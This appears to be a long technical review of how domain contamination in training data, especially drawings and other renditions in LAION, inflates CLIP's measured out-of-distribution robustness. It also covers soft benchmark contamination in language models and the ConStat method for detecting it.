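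recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of natural images that the classifier labels natural, FP (false positives) is the number of other images that it labels natural, and FN (false negatives) is the number of natural images that it does not label natural. Precision is the share of images labeled natural that are natural, and recall is the share of natural images that the classifier labels natural. The classifier gives each image a confidence score, and requiring a higher score for the natural label usually raises precision and lowers recall.

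For a dataset of photographs without drawings, precision matters much more than recall, since missing a photograph only makes the training set smaller. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared several classification methods, all starting from a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M. They set each classifier's threshold to give 98% precision on the validation images, then chose the classifier with the highest recall for each class.

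For natural images, the best method was a fine-tuned CLIP image network with three outputs, one for each label. For renditions, it was a density-ratio classifier, which learns to tell two groups of images apart and uses the result to estimate

p_ref(x) / p_shifted(x)

This ratio is the probability of image x in a reference group divided by its probability in the other group. Estimating either probability directly is very hard for images, but a classifier that separates the groups gives the ratio. If the groups are equally large and the classifier gives an 80% probability that x comes from the reference group, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

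| Classifier | Class it finds | Precision, validation | Recall, validation | Precision, final test | Recall, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Natural | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Density ratio | Rendition | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The final test has 1,000 images of each kind. By these figures, the first classifier accepts about 440 of the 1,000 natural images and wrongly accepts about 23 of the other 2,000. Its precision is 0.99 or 1.00 on the natural ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, but that is much weaker evidence, because a classifier that accepted images at random from a set that is 93% natural would have a precision of 0.93.

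The researchers ran both classifiers on every image and labelled it ambiguous when the classifiers disagreed, for example when neither assigned it to a domain. Images classified as natural under the strict thresholds became LAION-Natural (56,685,759 images), and those classified as renditions became LAION-Rendition (15,749,750 images).

### Renditions that pruning left behind

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the classifiers to examine existing training sets. One was the set from their 2023 experiment, from which they had removed every image closer to any of six test sets than ImageNet is. They report the composition at the strict thresholds and at the classifiers' default thresholds, which leave fewer images undecided.

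| Training set | Threshold | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | Strict | 28.40% | 63.70% | 7.90% |
| LAION-200M | Default | 60.74% | 25.41% | 13.86% |
| LAION-200M after pruning | Strict | 29.58% | 64.02% | 6.40% |
| LAION-200M after pruning | Default | 62.98% | 25.18% | 11.83% |
| ImageNet | Strict | 36.00% | 63.60% | 0.40% |
| ImageNet | Default | 89.20% | 9.62% | 1.18% |

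At the strict thresholds, "ambiguous" mostly means that the classifiers' confidence was too low. Nearly two-thirds of ImageNet falls into this group, although almost all of it consists of ordinary photographs.

Renditions make up 6.40% of the 187.5 million images in the pruned set, or about 12.0 million. (The paper's text gives around 11 million, which does not match its percentages.) LAION-200M had about 15.8 million before pruning, so removing everything close to the test images removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the strict classifier can identify.

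At least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M are renditions, but the true share is probably much higher. The rendition classifier found only 41% of the renditions in the final test. If it does about as well on the rest of LAION-200M, the strict share of 7.9% implies a true share of roughly 19%. Of the 13,000 hand-labeled images used to train the classifiers, 23% are renditions, which also suggests a higher share.

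### Images of the wrong domain in the test sets

The test sets are also contaminated. Photographs in a test of drawings can raise a photograph-trained model's score for an ability it may not have, and drawings in a test of photographs favor models trained on drawings. The table shows how many images in each test set come from the opposite domain, first in the hand-labelled sample of 1,000 and then according to the classifiers at their default thresholds. The last column shows the effect of cleaning the test sets by keeping only images that the strict classifiers placed in the intended domain.

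| Test set | Intended domain | Opposite domain, by hand | Opposite domain, by classifier | Images before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Natural | 1.6% | 1.2% | 50,000 → 17,864 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Natural | 0.5% | 1.4% | 10,000 → 3,604 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural | 0.7% | 0.5% | 7,500 → 3,244 |
| ObjectNet | Natural | 0.2% | 0.1% | 18,574 → 9,347 |
| DomainNet-Real | Natural | 11.1% | 7.6% | 175,327 → 60,148 |
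| ImageNet-Sketch | Rendition | 4.9% | 3.7% | 50,889 → 34,564 |
| ImageNet-R | Rendition | 2.2% | 9.8% | 30,000 → 15,847 |
| DomainNet-Clipart | Rendition | 4.8% | 8.3% | 48,833 → 30,536 |
| DomainNet-Infograph | Rendition | 13.4% | 11.2% | 53,201 → 14,957 |
| DomainNet-Painting | Rendition | 10.1% | 14.0% | 75,759 → 36,020 |
| DomainNet-Quickdraw | Rendition | 0.0% | 1.4% | 172,500 → 59,353 |
| DomainNet-Sketch | Rendition | 2.4% | 3.1% | 70,386 → 48,974 |

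DomainNet is the most contaminated. About one in nine of its "real" pictures is a rendition, and about one in ten of its paintings counts as natural under the texture rule. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also class ImageNet-R as considerably contaminated, meaning that at least 5% of its images come from the opposite domain. Their hand labels do not support this, since only 22 of the 1,000 labelled images are natural. Another 119 are ambiguous, however, and the classifier probably mistakes some of those for photographs.

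Cleaning also removes far more than the stray images. A hand count found that about 88% of the images in the seven rendition sets are renditions, but the cleaned sets keep only 48% of them. In DomainNet-Quickdraw, all 1,000 labelled images are renditions, yet cleaning removes almost two-thirds of the set. The remaining images are the most clearly stylised in each test and may be easier than the full set, so the results below include both the full and cleaned versions.

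### Accuracy after training on photographs alone

The main measure is relative corrected OOD accuracy. For a test set T and a training set size n, it is

r(T, n) = acc_T(n images without the test domain) / acc_T(n random unfiltered images)

Each term is the accuracy on T of a CLIP model trained on the images described in brackets. A value of 1 means the model does equally well without training on the test domain, and a value of 0.5 means it loses half its accuracy. Keeping n the same for both models matters because filtering shrinks the training set, and a smaller set would lower accuracy by itself.

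Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 model on each training set for 32 passes. LAION-Rand-57M is a random sample of LAION-200M, the same size as LAION-Natural. The two LAION-Mix sets are also that size, but they contain images from LAION-Rendition in place of 13 or 16 million of LAION-Natural's photographs. The scores are averages over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

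| Training set | Natural tests, original | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, original | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 39.72% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Rand-57M | 37.62% | 36.99% | 40.66% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 37.28% | 38.97% | 40.48% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 36.92% | 38.58% | 41.46% | 42.07% |
| Ratio of the first row to the second (calculated) | 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

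On the cleaned rendition tests, the photograph-only model gets 17.81% right and the model trained on a random sample gets 39.58%. The ratio is 17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45, so CLIP loses 55% of its accuracy on renditions when it has trained on almost no renditions. Among individual test sets, the ratio is around 0.4 for most rendition sets and around 1 or higher for natural ones.

Accuracy on photographs barely changed on the original natural tests and rose by 2.7 points on the cleaned ones, which suggests that this result is not simply due to filtering producing a worse training set. Part of the rise may come from using the same classifier to select both the training and cleaned test photographs, which makes the two sets more alike.

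The ratio is 0.54 on the original rendition tests, so the result does not depend on cleaning. The original tests contain some photographs, which should raise the ratio, while the cleaned tests leave out many less obvious renditions, which may lower it. The ratio for renditions in general is probably between 0.45 and 0.54.

The swap is the most convincing part of the experiment because it does not enlarge the training set. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raises accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests from 17.81% to 40.78%, while accuracy on photographs falls by less than one point. The gain must come from what the new images contain, and the most obvious difference is their style.

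The researchers also plotted effective robustness, using networks trained on ImageNet as the baseline. The LAION-Natural models were as robust as other LAION models on shifted photographs, but much less robust on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where they were much closer to the baseline. To check the baseline, the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on about one million ImageNet images that the classifier labeled natural, and compared them with networks trained on random ImageNet subsets of similar size. They found no significant difference, so the few renditions in ImageNet don't noticeably inflate the baseline.

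Mayilvahanan and colleagues claim in their abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is stronger than their results justify. An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance for tests with 200 or more classes, so CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs. In the one-line summary on their project page, they say only that the presence of such images in training "significantly influenced" CLIP's performance, which describes the evidence better.

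### Why pruning had so little effect

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues called the generalisation of their pruned models "stellar". In 2024, they wrote that their new result directly challenges the earlier paper. The two papers' measurements are compatible, though, because the experiments removed different training data.

Pruning left at least 12 million renditions in the training set, or about 22 million by the default thresholds. The swap experiment suggests that losing a few million from a set that large would barely lower a model's accuracy, since going from 13 to 16 million renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests by only 1.3 points. If CLIP's performance on sketches depended mainly on having trained on many other sketches, pruning should therefore cause only a small loss.

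The 2023 paper's narrower conclusion, that close resemblance to particular test images explains only a small part of CLIP's score, still stands. Its claim that the pruned model's remaining advantage over ImageNet-trained models comes from more generalisable features is weaker. CLIP had trained on millions of renditions and the ImageNet models on almost none, so most of that advantage could come from training on that style.

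Subtracting one paper's loss from the other's would not exactly separate the effect of copies from the effect of style. The 2023 models trained on about 190 million images and the 2024 models on 57 million or fewer, and the papers' averages include different test sets.

### Classifier errors and discarded images

The first possible flaw is that some renditions got into LAION-Natural. With a precision of 0.95, about 5% of its 57 million images, or 2.8 million, would not be natural. The real number is probably lower, because precision rises when the class is more common, and natural images seem to make up more than half of LAION-200M but only a third of the final test. Some of the errors will also be ambiguous images rather than clear renditions.

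These errors strengthen the conclusion, however many there are. If LAION-Natural contains some renditions, the photograph-only model had a little training on that style, and a perfectly clean training set should have produced a score below 17.81%. Any photographs left in the cleaned rendition tests would also raise that score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also report that the classifiers did almost as well on the majority-vote labels, with a precision of 0.95 for natural images and 0.97 for renditions.

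Ambiguous images are a more serious problem. They make up 64% of LAION-200M at the strict thresholds, and LAION-Natural excludes them all, so it differs from LAION-Rand-57M in more than its lack of clear renditions. Some of the drop in accuracy might come from removing images that mix both styles, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane. The researchers did not test this, but they expect that mixed images help considerably and that images belonging to neither domain do not.

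The swap answers part of this objection, because the LAION-Mix sets restore the lost accuracy using clear renditions alone. Renditions are therefore enough to produce CLIP's usual score, but they may not account for all of it in ordinary web data. The classifiers identify only 4.5 to 7.9 million renditions in LAION-Rand-57M, yet a model trained on that set does almost as well as one trained on LAION-Mix-13M. Ambiguous images could make up the difference. The classifiers may also have undercounted, since a true share of 19% to 23% would mean 11 to 13 million renditions, about as many as in LAION-Mix-13M. Under either explanation, the model was trained on drawn or partly drawn images, so which one is right matters little for deciding whether the original test was out-of-distribution.

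Discarding so many images could also have narrowed the range of photographs. LAION-Natural contains the images that the classifier rated most typical of photographs, so it probably lacks many retro, grainy or heavily filtered ones. Training on such images might make a model rely less on texture, which would help it with drawings. If so, a model trained on all the photographs in LAION-200M would do somewhat better on renditions than one trained on LAION-Natural. The experiment cannot measure the difference, because a filter loose enough to keep these photographs would also let in more drawings.

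Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not control which objects appear in each set. If some objects appear online mostly as drawings, removing drawings also removes most examples of those objects. This is unlikely to explain much of the loss on the ImageNet tests, because ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R use ImageNet's classes, and the photograph-only model recognises photographs of those classes about as well as before. It is a more plausible explanation for the loss on DomainNet, which includes many classes that ImageNet lacks.

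### Larger datasets, other models and other shifts

The strict filter yielded only 57 million photographs, so the researchers could not test larger training sets. They repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images and found that the ratio stayed very consistent. They trained about 28 CLIP models in total, which took roughly 8,000 hours on A100 processors. They argue that a result that holds across a fourteenfold range of sizes should also hold for larger datasets, especially since earlier work found that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data, not the amount.

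This is reasonable for OpenAI's CLIP, whose 400 million training images are about seven times as many as LAION-Natural has. But the ratio may not stay constant as models become more accurate. If a model trained on much more unfiltered data got 75% of renditions right, a constant ratio of 0.45 would put its photograph-only counterpart at 34%. One could equally assume that the ratio of the two models' odds of being right stays constant, which is how Taori and colleagues' logit scale treats accuracy. In the 57-million comparison, the photograph-only model's odds are about a third of the other model's, so odds of 3 to 1 would become about 1 to 1, or 50%. Both forecasts imply a large loss, and the results can't rule out either one, because even the largest unfiltered model in the experiment averages only about 40% on renditions.

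All the CLIP models in the comparison share one architecture and one training method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues address this limitation by citing Fang and colleagues, who found similar effective robustness in models trained on the same kind of data with different methods. That makes a similar effect likely in other image classifiers, though no one seems to have repeated the retraining with a different kind of model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet gave results in line with the photograph-only experiment, and suggests that standard tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness because they are too easy.

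The experiment also covers only one shift, from natural images to renditions. The researchers chose it because people interpret drawings easily, while image classifiers often depend on texture. They expect the same findings for other domains because they consider domain contamination a general problem, and they say the method needs only a small labelled dataset for each new shift. They left tests of other shifts for future work because of the manual effort and because they thought the findings might be redundant. They concede that some shifts will be hard to define well enough to train a classifier.

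The method may well transfer to other shifts, but the effect of contamination may differ between them. Drawings lack most of the texture that a model learns from photographs, so it makes sense that a model trained without drawings does much worse on them. A shift that changes the image less, such as light rain, might leave the ratio close to 1 even if the training data contained many rainy pictures. Fog and darkness also vary by degree, so a rule for labelling them would have to specify how much of either is enough to count.

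## How seeing part of a domain changes scores on the rest

Training on photographs alone is an extreme case, because a real training set usually covers part of a test domain. For example, it might contain many sketches but none of a particular object. Whether those sketches help the model recognize a sketch of that object depends on how it combines what it has learned about styles and about objects.

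Suppose a model has trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and now has to recognise a sketch of a dog. Let u(style, object) be the vector that the model computes for an image. If style and object each make a separate contribution, then

u(style, object) = u(style) + u(object)

and it follows that

u(sketch, dog) = u(photo, dog) + u(sketch, cat) − u(photo, cat)

Every combination on the right occurs in training, so the model can place a sketch of a dog correctly without having trained on one. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that when vectors add up like this, a model needs only two combinations for each style and each object to generalise perfectly to the rest. The same holds for the values of any other pair of properties.

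A network will not necessarily learn such vectors. Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on controlled image sets with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour. More images of the same combinations did not help with unseen combinations, but a wider range of property values and combinations did. CLIP and DINO (a family of image networks trained without captions) did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. These results make it plausible that training on sketches of some objects helps with sketches of others, but they do not show by how much.

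### Four training mixtures

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues measured the effect for image styles in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). Their main experiments start with ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet's photographs, and add images from DomainNet's other five styles (clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches). DomainNet has no captions, so they wrote simple ones such as "a sketch of a lion".

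When sketches are the test domain, the test images are sketches of 15 classes, including banana, lion and saxophone. The model chooses among the names of all 345 DomainNet classes, so the other 330 classes appear as possible answers but never as correct ones. Kempf and colleagues compared four training mixtures, all of which include photographs of every class:

- Natural-only has almost nothing but photographs.
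- Leave-out-domain adds the four other styles but no sketches.
- Low-diversity compositional adds sketches of the 330 other classes to the photographs, but no other styles.
- High-diversity compositional adds both the four other styles and sketches of the 330 other classes.

The leave-out mixture tests domain generalization, which means recognising known classes in a style absent from training. The two compositional mixtures test compositional generalization, which means recognising a known class in a known style when the two never occurred together in training.

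Kempf and colleagues also trained models on variants of the compositional mixtures. In one variant, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that are not among the 345 possible answers. In another, they added sketches of the 15 test classes to estimate how well the model could do when trained directly on such sketches.

| Training mixture | Sketches in training | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes |
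|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | None | 19.5% |
| Photographs | 330 other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Photographs | Objects not among the possible answers | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles | None | 30.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles | 330 other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles | Objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photographs and four other styles | All 345 classes, including the test classes | 44.3% |

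Adding only other styles raises accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, clipart and paintings helped most with recognising sketches, while infographics and quick drawings helped little or hurt slightly. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognising clipart.

The leave-out model never trained on DomainNet's sketches, so it is free of domain contamination if sketches count as their own domain. But it did train on clipart and paintings, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues group with sketches in one rendition domain. By their definition, only the photograph-only model is clean. Its accuracy is 0.44 times that of the model trained on all 345 classes of sketches, close to the ratio of 0.45 that they found on cleaned rendition tests with far more data. The agreement is partly luck, because the two ratios use different comparison models.

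The 44.3% is also not an upper limit, since a model trained only on photographs and sketches of all 345 classes reached 50.3%. Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets similar in total size, so adding other styles probably meant including fewer sketches.

### When sketches of other objects mislead the model

Surprisingly, the table shows that sketches of the 330 other classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. In training, every DomainNet sketch shows one of those 330 classes, so the model can learn to associate the sketch style with their names. This association is always wrong on the test, where every sketch shows one of the remaining 15 classes. For example, the model may label a sketch of a lion "tiger" because it has trained on sketches of tigers.

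Sketches of objects that are not possible answers avoid this problem, because the model cannot choose those objects' names even if it associates them with sketches. They raised accuracy by 7.6 points over photographs alone and by 6.8 points over the mixture with four other styles. The second gain closes about half of the gap between 30.1% and 44.3%. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that sketches of some objects help CLIP recognise sketches of others.

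The replacement changed more than the class names, since the new sketches came from a different collection and showed different objects. To address this, Kempf and colleagues kept all the ImageNet-Sketch images in the mixture and varied how many of the 330 classes also appeared as sketches. Accuracy generally rose as they removed those classes, with two exceptions. This supports the shortcut explanation. A further test would be to offer the model only the 15 correct class names as answers, which should remove most of the harm if the shortcut is responsible.

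The paper's results are less clear about how often partial exposure lowers accuracy than its summary suggests. In the main experiment, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, a larger difference than the reported spread between training runs (1.4 points for the first figure and 0.8 for the second). But Kempf and colleagues also tested six combinations of image network, base dataset and loss function, each on clipart and sketches. Adding the 330 classes to photographs alone lowered accuracy in 10 of these 12 comparisons. When the training set already included other styles, adding the 330 classes lowered accuracy in five comparisons and raised it in seven. Partial exposure therefore seems to lower accuracy fairly reliably when the rest of the training data is uniform, and to have no consistent effect when that data is varied.

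The harm also occurs in ordinary classifiers trained on class labels, not just in CLIP. Their scores on sketches fell from 27.4% to 22.2% when Kempf and colleagues added the 330 classes to the mixture with other styles, and rose to 30.1% with sketches of objects outside the list of answers.

Contamination can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. If a model has trained on sketches of the tested classes, its score will overstate how well it handles an unfamiliar style. But if it has trained only on sketches of other classes, its score may be lower than if it had trained on no sketches. A developer could create a similar problem by adding night-time images of cars and lorries to a training set that has only daytime images of pedestrians, although Kempf and colleagues did not test this.

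This shortcut should be weaker with web data, which contain drawings of so many things, but the evidence is mixed. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images that already includes many sketches and clipart images. When the other styles were present, adding the 330 classes raised accuracy on sketches slightly, from 51.2% to 51.7%, which they attribute to the drawings already in CC12M. But without the other styles, adding the same classes lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%, the largest drop in the 24 comparisons. One possible reason the drawings in CC12M did not prevent this drop is that the added captions use exactly the class names that appear in the test, which may create a stronger association than ordinary web captions do.

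Training on the tested classes has a more predictable effect. Kempf and colleagues added increasing numbers of images of the 15 test classes, in the test style, to the training data, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added. They reached the best score only after adding as many images as the test set contained. In this experiment, a handful of sketches of the tested objects would therefore have inflated the score only slightly.

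Kempf and colleagues propose that compositional generalization explains why CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches in the 2023 pruning experiment. This is plausible, since millions of drawings of other things remained. But pruning may also have left some drawings of the tested classes that did not closely resemble any test image, in which case CLIP would not have needed to combine a known style with a known object.

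### Shared features and circuits

If a model recognises sketches of dogs using what it learned from photographs of dogs, it should process both kinds of image in similar ways. Kempf and colleagues looked for this similarity in the final image vectors and in the computations that produce them.

They analyzed the final vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each vector down into a few features that people can often interpret. For each class, they counted how many of the most important features two styles shared. The styles shared more features in models trained on more styles. Compared with training on photographs alone, the overlap for sketches was 4.1 percentage points higher with the leave-out mixture and 3.4 points higher with the high-diversity compositional mixture. For clipart, it was about 7 points higher with both mixtures. These figures come from the CC12M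 models, because the method extracted poor features from the models used for the main results.

A model trained on quick drawings (crude doodles) of the 330 other classes, together with all the other styles, recognised 50.7% of quick drawings of those 330 classes but only 1.7% of quick drawings of the 15 test classes. Its ability to recognise quick drawings barely transferred to classes it had not seen in that style.

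Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, which might have led CLIP to treat quick drawings as a separate group. When they retrained the model with captions that never mentioned the style, the vectors for quick drawings moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the test classes fell to 0.7%.

They therefore examined the model's circuits, the groups of connected neurons that contribute most to a prediction. For each class in each style, they estimated how much setting a neuron's output to zero would change the prediction, kept the most influential 10% of neurons in every layer, and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. They then compared the circuits between styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.218 for quick drawings and 0.268 for the other styles. Quick drawings also shared fewer neurons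 with the other styles and had less similar intermediate vectors.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalization requires enough shared features and circuitry. Their results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because quick drawings, the only style on which models failed so completely, also look very different from the other styles. Their unusual appearance could cause both the separate circuits and the low accuracy. A stronger test would change how much circuitry a model shares across styles while keeping the images the same. The results give stronger support to the practical lesson that a model can be highly accurate on the classes it has seen in a style and still be almost unable to recognise other classes in that style.

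### Mixing photographs and renditions

Kempf and colleagues used small training sets of about half a million to 10 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mixed LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition in varying proportions at a larger scale, but did not control which objects appeared in each style.

In one experiment, they kept the total number of images fixed and varied the share of renditions to find the mixture with the best overall accuracy, giving equal weight to tests of natural images and tests of renditions. In the text of the paper, they put the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but in the plot's caption they put it between 1:1 and 3:1. The most likely explanation is that one of the two statements reverses the order of the ratio, since the ranges would then match. Only a ratio of 1:1 is consistent with both as written.

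The accuracies they list for two mixtures are consistent with either range. The sets have 13 and 16 million renditions out of 57 million images, or about 1:3.4 and 1:2.6 renditions to natural images. The average of the natural and rendition scores on the cleaned tests rises from 39.9% for the first set to 40.3% for the second. Even a ratio of 1:3 would mean that a quarter of the training images are renditions, more than any of the estimates for LAION-200M. A developer who cared more about photographs than drawings would want fewer renditions than this equally weighted average suggests.

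In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with natural-image sets of different sizes and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP evidently learns something from photographs that it can use for drawings once it has trained on some drawings, which agrees with Kempf and colleagues' evidence on shared features. Still, a small number of renditions raised rendition accuracy more than a much larger number of extra photographs did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, but the benefit soon levelled off.

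The share of a training set from the test domain is therefore a poor guide to how much that domain raises the score. A million drawings may raise the score more in a set with 50 million photographs than in one with five million, even though they are a smaller share of it, because the model can combine them with more knowledge about objects.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

Two other papers from 2025 are about how the frequency of objects in CLIP's training data affects its ability to handle new combinations of them. Both deal with several objects in one picture rather than with styles, so they are only indirectly relevant to domain contamination.

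Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP could match photographs with their captions when the objects in them had never all appeared together in one training image. It did almost as well on these as on familiar combinations. They could predict its success from the average frequency of the objects,

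f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

where f(oᵢ) is the number of training images that contain object i. This is a geometric mean, so one rare object lowers it a great deal. An object that appears a million times and one that appears 100 times have a mean of 10,000, the same as two objects that appear 10,000 times each. On this evidence, the rarest object in a picture limits how well CLIP handles it.

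Their definition of a new combination is loose, as they partly acknowledge. A picture of a dog, a sofa and a lamp counts as new if no training image has all three, even if every pair is common. Their software could also have missed objects in the training images, which would make some familiar combinations look new.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured how often two words appear together in LAION-400M captions, relative to chance, with pointwise mutual information:

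PMI(a, b) = ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that a caption contains word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both a and b. If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second object, and asked CLIP to name the first. Accuracy correlated strongly with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) (r = 0.97). It was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than for the 5% with the most associated. Larger models reduced this gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Some of the gap could come from the image generator, which may draw odd pairs less clearly. But pasting small pictures of unrelated objects into real ImageNet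 photographs also lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because they score answers differently. Wiedemer and colleagues' main results count a match as correct if it is among the model's top ten choices, whereas Qu and Xie required the right answer to come first. CLIP can apparently recombine familiar objects, but it makes more mistakes when the combination is rare. The same may be true of combinations of objects and styles. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their results could extend to combinations such as texture and shape, but they could not test style because their method could not reliably label it in millions of images.

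Qu and Xie also fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects. The gap on new photographs of this kind shrank from 10 points to one, but the link between PMI and accuracy on the generated images barely changed. The model improved on one test of unusual combinations but did not become much better at handling them in general.

### Reworded test items in language models

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in language models in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that poses the same underlying problem as a test item in different words, and soft contamination as training on semantic duplicates. If the gains from this training extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, they call the result shallow generalization.

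A search of the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, found semantic duplicates for about 76% of problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming and for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Several standard filters, including those that developers of major models have described, removed few of these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

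Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, into two halves of 125 items. They generated four semantic duplicates of each item in one half and put these 500 duplicates into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this set scored higher on the other half than models trained on clean examples, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

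They call this rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples realistic, but they estimated it for MBPP. They found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, and a simple Python exercise is probably much easier to duplicate by accident than a long story problem. Part of Olmo 3's gain also comes from a decline in the clean model, whose accuracy on the unseen half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

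The evidence that these gains are shallow is weaker still. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark for MuSR, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was a test of science questions. The gain did carry over from MBPP to HumanEval, the most similar pair and one where the model scored well above chance. Both are programming tests, and accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates.

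As with images, seeing part of a domain can raise a model's score on test items that have no copies in its training data, so removing copies does not correct the score.

A semantic duplicate rewords a particular test item, whereas another sketch of a dog does not reword the test sketch, and a sketch of a chair is even less closely tied to it. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on items that were similar to benchmark items but not duplicates, accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on ZebraLogic. In CLIP, however, training images that resemble test items only in style can raise accuracy a great deal.

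The gains also seem to spread further in images, because several image benchmarks share the rendition style. Language benchmarks have no domain as obvious as renditions. MuSR may be close to a domain of its own, because its items share a format and a way of building problems. A researcher can use an image classifier to filter sketches out of a training set. But to filter out everything that gives a model practice on MuSR, the researcher would first have to work out what its items have in common.

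## Checking and correcting a model that cannot be retrained

Outsiders often lack both the training data and the large amount of computing power needed to retrain a model without the test domain. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the ten highest-ranked language models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had a fully disclosed training set. OpenAI also never released the training data for CLIP.

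The remaining option is to test the finished model. Anyone with access can run it on new inputs, sometimes read the probabilities it assigns, and fine-tune it if its weights are public. Most detection methods that work under these conditions come from research on language models, or on vision-language models that answer written questions about pictures. They were mostly designed to find leaked test items, so it is unclear whether they can detect domain contamination at all.

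### Comparing scores with a reference benchmark

A model that has memorised a test should do better on it than on a similar test it has never seen. The raw scores can't be compared directly, because one test may simply be harder. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models to correct for difficulty. They define contamination by its effect, as a score that is inflated and does not generalise, whatever caused it. Their test has four steps:

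1. Choose the model M to check and the benchmark D on which its score looks suspicious.
2. Choose a set of reference models and a reference benchmark that measures the same ability as D.
3. Run the reference models on both benchmarks and fit a curve H that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on D.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one, and estimate how likely a gap of that size would be for a clean model.

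The estimated inflation is

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S_D(M) and S_ref(M) are the model's scores on D and on the reference benchmark. To fit H, Dekoninck and colleagues rank the reference models separately on each benchmark, pair the scores rank by rank, and draw a smooth curve through the pairs. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on D. It actually scores 72% on D, so δ is 35 points. They repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and test items to see how much δ varies by chance.

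The reference benchmark can contain reworded versions of the test items, new items of the same kind, or items from a different benchmark for the same task. This choice determines what contamination ConStat can detect. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on leaked test items in various ways and kept 61 of the resulting models. Each had trained on only half of a benchmark, so its score on the other half showed the true inflation. With reworded items as the reference, ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the exact test items. With new items, it detected 98.4% of all 61, and its estimates of the inflation were close to the true values (r² = 0.94). Training on reworded questions from GSM8k, a mathematics benchmark, inflated one model's score by 50 points. ConStat estimated that inflation at −7 points using reworded items and 56 points using new items.

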